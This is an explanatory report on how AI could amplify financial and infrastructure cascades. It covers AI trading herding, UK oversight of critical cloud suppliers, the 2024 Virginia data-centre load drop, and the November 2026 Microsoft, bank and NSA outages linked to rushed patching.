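1. The weakness is there before the AI. The funds have borrowed heavily, buyers are scarce, and no fund can see how much the others owe.
2. AI systems that process the same data well are likely to reach the same view of the bad news at about the same time.
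3. Each system has reason to expect the others to sell, so it does best by selling first.
4. The systems can trade in minutes, so the price may fall below 85 before a lender or central bank can act.
5. Funds that can no longer cover their debts have to sell other assets too, which spreads the losses to funds that never held the bond.

The VoxEU column *AI financial crises* estimates that stress that once took days or weeks to unfold could do so in minutes or hours. It also allows that if the funds' systems all judged the news to be minor, they would hold or buy within minutes, and the panic might never start.

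In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how well the authorities engage with AI. They propose that the authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of financial firms, and set up crisis facilities that act automatically. In the example, a central bank that automatically lent 90 against each bond would remove most of the reason to sell first. But funds might borrow more if they could count on the loan.

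Steps 3 and 4 have happened with much simpler programs. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) gives the example of the October 1987 stock market crash, when many investors used "portfolio insurance", an automated strategy that sells as prices fall. The selling pushed prices down further, which triggered more selling. In the brief "flash crash" of 2010, automated trades set off further automated trades.

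AI agents that trade on their own are still rare. DIGIT reports that 80 per cent of firms in the 2026 UK survey had deployed agents of some kind, but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网. Human traders who all take advice from similar models could still herd, but probably more slowly than autonomous agents would, and some would disagree with the advice.

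### An experiment in which AI herded less

Experiments can partly show whether language models herd at all. In the simplest game used to test this, players take turns deciding whether to buy an asset at a fixed price. Each player sees what earlier players did and gets a private hint about whether the asset is good, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the first two players get good hints and buy, and the third gets a bad one. Two good hints and one bad one still make it 70 per cent likely that the asset is good, so the third player should buy too, as should everyone after that, whatever their own hints. The whole group could therefore buy a bad asset because the first two hints were wrong.

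In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models made more rational decisions than people had, and relied mostly on their private information rather than market trends. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

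However, when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models towards maximising profit, the models could be induced to herd in cases where herding is profitable, as it is for the third player above. Trading firms are likely to give their models similar instructions. In other versions of the experiment, the models showed some human biases. Liu's discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* treats both AI's effect on herding and herding's effect on stability as ambiguous.

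In a laboratory, the researchers know which hint each player got, so they can tell a player who copied the crowd from one who had independent reasons to agree with it. This is rarely possible with market data, where both appear only as purchases.

But the experiment mainly tests copying, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann worry mainly about traders who reason alike. In the laboratory, different players can get different hints. Ten trading systems that use similar models to interpret the same news have, in effect, the same hint, so even if each acts on its own information, they will all make the same trade. The experiment therefore weakens the case that AI will follow the crowd, but it has little bearing on the argument about common data and speed. It also can't show what happens when traders have debts to repay and each sale changes the next price.

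### Supervising the suppliers

Regulators have made more progress with outages than with herding. A major cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Each firm may have had good reasons to choose its supplier, but *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that concentration turns such "individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability", which no single bank can fix by managing its own contracts well.

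Parliament gave UK regulators powers over these suppliers in 2023, but the regulators could not use them until the Treasury designated companies as critical third parties. The Treasury named the first four in July 2026: the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can now gather information from the four companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict.

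UK financial regulators' powers over critical third parties cover only services to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The regulators are still working out how to recover the cost of this supervision and have asked for views by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

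The EU has a parallel regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025 it designated 19 technology companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight. Cooperation is useful because a bank in London and one in Frankfurt may depend on the same data centres.

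A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate both AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Google and Microsoft supply both kinds of service, but the UK list includes no company that mainly develops AI models. Adding one would let regulators ask about its outages and flaws. It would do little to stop competing models from making similar mistakes, because each supplier could pass its own tests and all of them could still fail on the same day. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes its AI Consortium's work on concentration among model providers. The consortium is a forum where the regulators consult industry and other outside experts.

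## How failures spread between sectors, and the outages of November 2026

A failure usually spreads from one sector to the next only if it outlasts the second sector's reserves. Suppose a town's mobile phone masts have four hours of battery power and its water towers hold a day's supply. A three-hour power cut does little harm. If the repair takes longer than four hours, the repair crews lose phone service, and if that delays the repair to 30 hours, the taps run dry too.

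The third premise, that failures spread faster than people can contain them, therefore depends on repair times and reserves as well as on the speed of the first failure. AI can affect all three and also adds new connections between sectors.

These connections run in both directions. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, transport and communications. AI in turn needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator's forecasting model runs in a distant data centre, the grid depends on that data centre, which may draw its power from the same grid.

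A short blackout wouldn't necessarily shut down the AI, since large data centres have backup generators. The data link between the data centre and the operator might fail first. This loop is most dangerous after a long blackout, when the operator may need the AI to restore the power that the AI runs on. A restoration plan that staff can follow without the AI removes that problem.

ARI (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, maps AI's links with other sectors. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group wants the US government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and argues that one attack on AI's underlying technology could have cascading effects across several industries. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that the effects of disruptions at data centres could also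 spread across industries. Both mainly warn about what could happen. In one of the best-documented incidents so far, the data centres kept working and the problem was on the grid.

### The Virginia event of July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, grid demand from data centres in northern Virginia fell within a couple of minutes by about 1,500 MW, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, published a review of the incident in January 2025.

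According to NERC, the disturbance began when a lightning arrester, a device that protects against voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Protective equipment disconnected the line, then automatically reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the grid had six faults in 82 seconds, and the voltage dipped briefly each time.

A data centre's backup system can carry its computers through a single voltage dip. But after three dips within a minute, some of these systems switched the computers to backup power and kept them there until somebody reconnected them by hand. This left the grid with 1,500 MW more supply than demand. Its frequency rose from 60 cycles a second to 60.047, voltage also rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally raises voltage.

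The grid coped easily with this. A much larger loss of demand could push frequency or voltage high enough for power stations to disconnect automatically, and the surplus could then turn into a shortage. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station but have much less experience of losing this much demand at once. No single data centre was big enough to matter, but many responded to the same dips in the same way, which made this a common-mode failure that might have started a cascade.

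No AI system made a mistake in Virginia, and data centres run much besides AI. But AI adds to the size of the next such event, because it is a main reason companies are building so many large data centres.

NERC began its formal response with an alert in September 2025, which recommended that grid companies gather better data on large loads and study how those loads behave during disturbances. Companies must report back on such an alert, but its recommendations are not enforceable. NERC's rules at the time applied to the companies that own, plan and run the grid, so only the local utility could require data centres to stay connected through repeated dips, as a condition of connection.

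### Microsoft's outage of 12 November

The outages of November 2026 are a harder test, because several essential services failed within a week and some officials blamed AI. Microsoft's outage came first. It began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, late morning on the US east coast, and lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, couldn't reach their mailboxes. Businesses, governments, schools and health-care providers reported disrupted communications, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026).

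In its final report, dated 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that pass traffic to Exchange Online. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. The load was heavy because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service) had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the gateways would have handled this load without the defect.

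Microsoft had introduced the defect in July with a fix made specifically for these servers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the fix passed its load tests, but Microsoft had run them mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe. The fix then ran without trouble for more than three months. In its preliminary report, Microsoft put the missing capacity at nearly 14 per cent, though it attributed the loss to an unrelated fault rather than to maintenance. With 14 per cent of servers gone, each remaining server has to carry about 16 per cent more load.

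When a server locked up, Microsoft's automatic safeguards moved its traffic to servers that were still working, which then locked up as well. In under two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding. The ten power lines failed in the same way, except that here the defect had lowered the load every server could handle. Nobody knew this, so Microsoft had less spare capacity than it thought.

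Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the separation between regions then failed to confine the problem to one region. Waiting traffic swamped servers as soon as engineers restarted them. The usual tools for undoing a change were little help because the faulty change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage started.

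Within Microsoft's network, the third premise held. The failure spread automatically, and people took most of a day to reverse it. Turning away some of the traffic early might have saved the rest. But the failure had much less effect on other sectors. Office Watch reports that Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people. An organisation without email can also still use the telephone.

Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents as the cause, according to *Microsoft apologises for 24-hour global outage, blames tech glitch* (Gupta, 2026). The affected services included Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so a company that had moved routine work from email to Copilot as a precaution could have lost access to both.

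### The banks and the National Security Agency

Tucker and Toropin (2026) reported in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* that a technical problem at JPMorgan Chase on Monday 16 November had ripple effects in the financial system. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages the same week. It is unclear whether the three banks' problems shared a cause, whether one contributed to another, or whether they happened close together by coincidence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, asked lenders about the impact.

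The next day, NSANet went down. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, use this internal network for classified information. The NSA described the outage as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational. The outage may have been linked to a series of software upgrades, according to *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

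Neither the banks nor the NSA has published an account like Microsoft's of which component failed first, what else failed as a result and why the backups didn't help. That makes it hard to say whether these failures were cascades.

### Did hurried patches cause the outages?

A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw, often one that an attacker could exploit. AI models have become very good at finding such flaws, and attackers have similar models, so organisations feel they have to patch quickly. On 18 November the *Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused that week's outages. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that the newspaper relied on three people familiar with the private talks. They said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

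Two people partly confirmed this on the record. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state and national security adviser, said companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works", according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). He was speaking about patching in general and didn't tie it to a particular bank or agency. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages, according to Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026). Warner's office may have learned this from the same private talks as the newspaper's sources, so the two accounts may not be independent.

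The number of patches has grown. Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed about 1,400 flaws, roughly eight times the 170 or so fixed a year earlier. By 18 November the company had fixed more than 1,200 that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. The ratio was higher in November than in October, even though the 2026 count was lower, because Microsoft had fixed only about 60 flaws in November 2025.

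More patches can produce more outages even if each one is as safe as before. Suppose a bank installs 50 patches a month and one in a thousand causes an outage. It can expect an outage every 20 months. With 400 patches a month, it can expect one every two and a half months, and if hurried testing doubles the risk per patch, one about every five weeks. The real increase is probably smaller, since Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update. Still, Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

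The argument against the claim is that nobody has publicly identified the patches. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), by the fact-checking site Crosscheck, rates the newspaper's main claim misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA have given explanations that contradict it. It rates as unproven the broader idea that AI-accelerated patching caused a wave of outages.

The contradiction is clear for the FAA, since a bad router installation is not a hurried security patch. It is weaker for the NSA, because routine maintenance often consists of installing patches. The word "scheduled" suggests the maintenance was not an emergency, but an agency with a backlog of urgent fixes might well install them in its next scheduled slot.

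Other official statements are compatible with both views. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that there was no indication the outages were related, and Rubio said they had different causes. But if several organisations each rushed out different patches because they all feared AI-assisted attackers, their outages would share a cause without being technically connected. This would be a common-mode failure in how people work, and investigators who looked only for a shared component or attacker would miss it.

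VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, call the outages the first real wave of unintended consequences from increasingly powerful AI. But they also list routine updates to ageing equipment among the causes, and they put the air traffic failure in that category. The evidence is too uneven to support a single conclusion about all of that week's outages.

| Outage | AI as a failing component | AI as an indirect cause |
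|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Microsoft rules out AI agents | Unlikely: the faulty fix dated from July and had passed its tests |
| Air traffic, 13 November | No sign of it | No sign of it: the trouble followed a router installation |
| Banks, week of 16 November | No sign of it | Plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources and a senator's office |
| NSA, 17 November | No sign of it | Plausible, with some support from the reports of software upgrades |

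Microsoft hasn't explained how it found the problem that the July fix addressed, so AI could have helped find it. But the fix passed its load tests and ran for three months, which makes it a poor example of a rushed patch.

None of the four outages is known to have begun with an AI system giving a wrong answer or taking a wrong action, so they give little support to the argument that critical services fail because they depend on AI. If the patching claim is right, AI can disrupt an organisation that doesn't use it by speeding up the discovery of flaws in that organisation's ordinary software. The three premises don't cover this kind of disruption, and removing AI from control rooms would not prevent it.

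### AI as a brake on cascades

The tools that add to the patching load also find weaknesses before attackers do. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser now at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says AI helps both attackers and defenders but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders. She says it lets companies find ten times as many vulnerabilities, but accepts that some patches will cause problems when companies install so many. The OT Cyber Coalition's 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include more AI-enabled defence of industrial equipment.

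Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. If he is right, November's disruption may be temporary. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The comparison holds only if companies eventually run out of flaws to fix. But they keep writing new software, much of it now with AI, and a more capable model may find flaws that the previous one missed.

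AI could also shorten the cascade itself. At Microsoft, an AI monitoring system that recognised the pattern after the first few servers locked up could have recommended holding some traffic back. But an automatic safeguard spread the failure while working as its designers intended. An AI that had learned from ordinary server failures, where moving the traffic is the right response, might have done the same thing faster.

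To find out whether AI prevents more harm than it causes, investigators would need to know whether a recent change triggered each outage, whether that change fixed a flaw found by AI, and whether staff had cut the testing short. They would also need to know how many patches caused no trouble. If the number of outages per thousand patches has stayed flat, the problem is the number of patches, but if it has risen, the problem is probably that staff are rushing them.

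The benefits are harder to count because a prevented attack leaves no outage to investigate. Researchers could compare similar organisations that patched at different speeds to see whether the slower ones had more break-ins and the faster ones more self-inflicted outages. To assess containment, they could compare how long operators took to find the source of a fault with and without AI, and how much of the system they had lost by then. Published figures from these comparisons would be far better evidence than another list of outages.

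Data suggest that not every patch is urgent. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 software vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4 per cent, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. But operators can't reliably predict which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. Better predictions would let them patch those at once and test the other patches properly. The share exploited may also rise as AI makes it easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

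### The case for building in resilience early

Pendleton and his co-authors published their paper on 3 December, after the outages. They broadly recommend holding AI in critical infrastructure to the kind of resilience standards and practices that already exist for other risky technologies, and doing so now. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies.

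Pendleton and colleagues' argument is mostly about timing. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, with higher stakes. They expect AI to gradually replace human workers, which would leave fewer chances to intervene during a failure. A utility that keeps its old forecasting system alongside the AI has to pay to maintain both, but scrapping the old system could cost much more if the utility later wants it back and has to rebuild it and find people who know how to use it.

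One objection is that a company that pays for backup systems, spare servers and practice in working by hand may lose business to one that doesn't. Pendleton and colleagues reply that enough money is flowing into AI to cover the expense. That may be true for the companies building data centres, but a small water utility doesn't receive that investment, so its customers would have to pay.

The other objection is that longer testing delays useful AI and leaves known flaws open to attackers, and the paper acknowledges that US politicians are wary of regulation and keen to stay ahead in AI. Operators can reduce the delay by installing a patch on a few machines and watching them for a day or two before installing it on the rest. This would catch many bad patches with little delay, but it would not have caught Microsoft's, whose flaw appeared only under peak traffic on newer servers. Finding the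 flaw in July would have required a realistic load test on the newest machines, and containing the failure in November would have required working barriers between regions.
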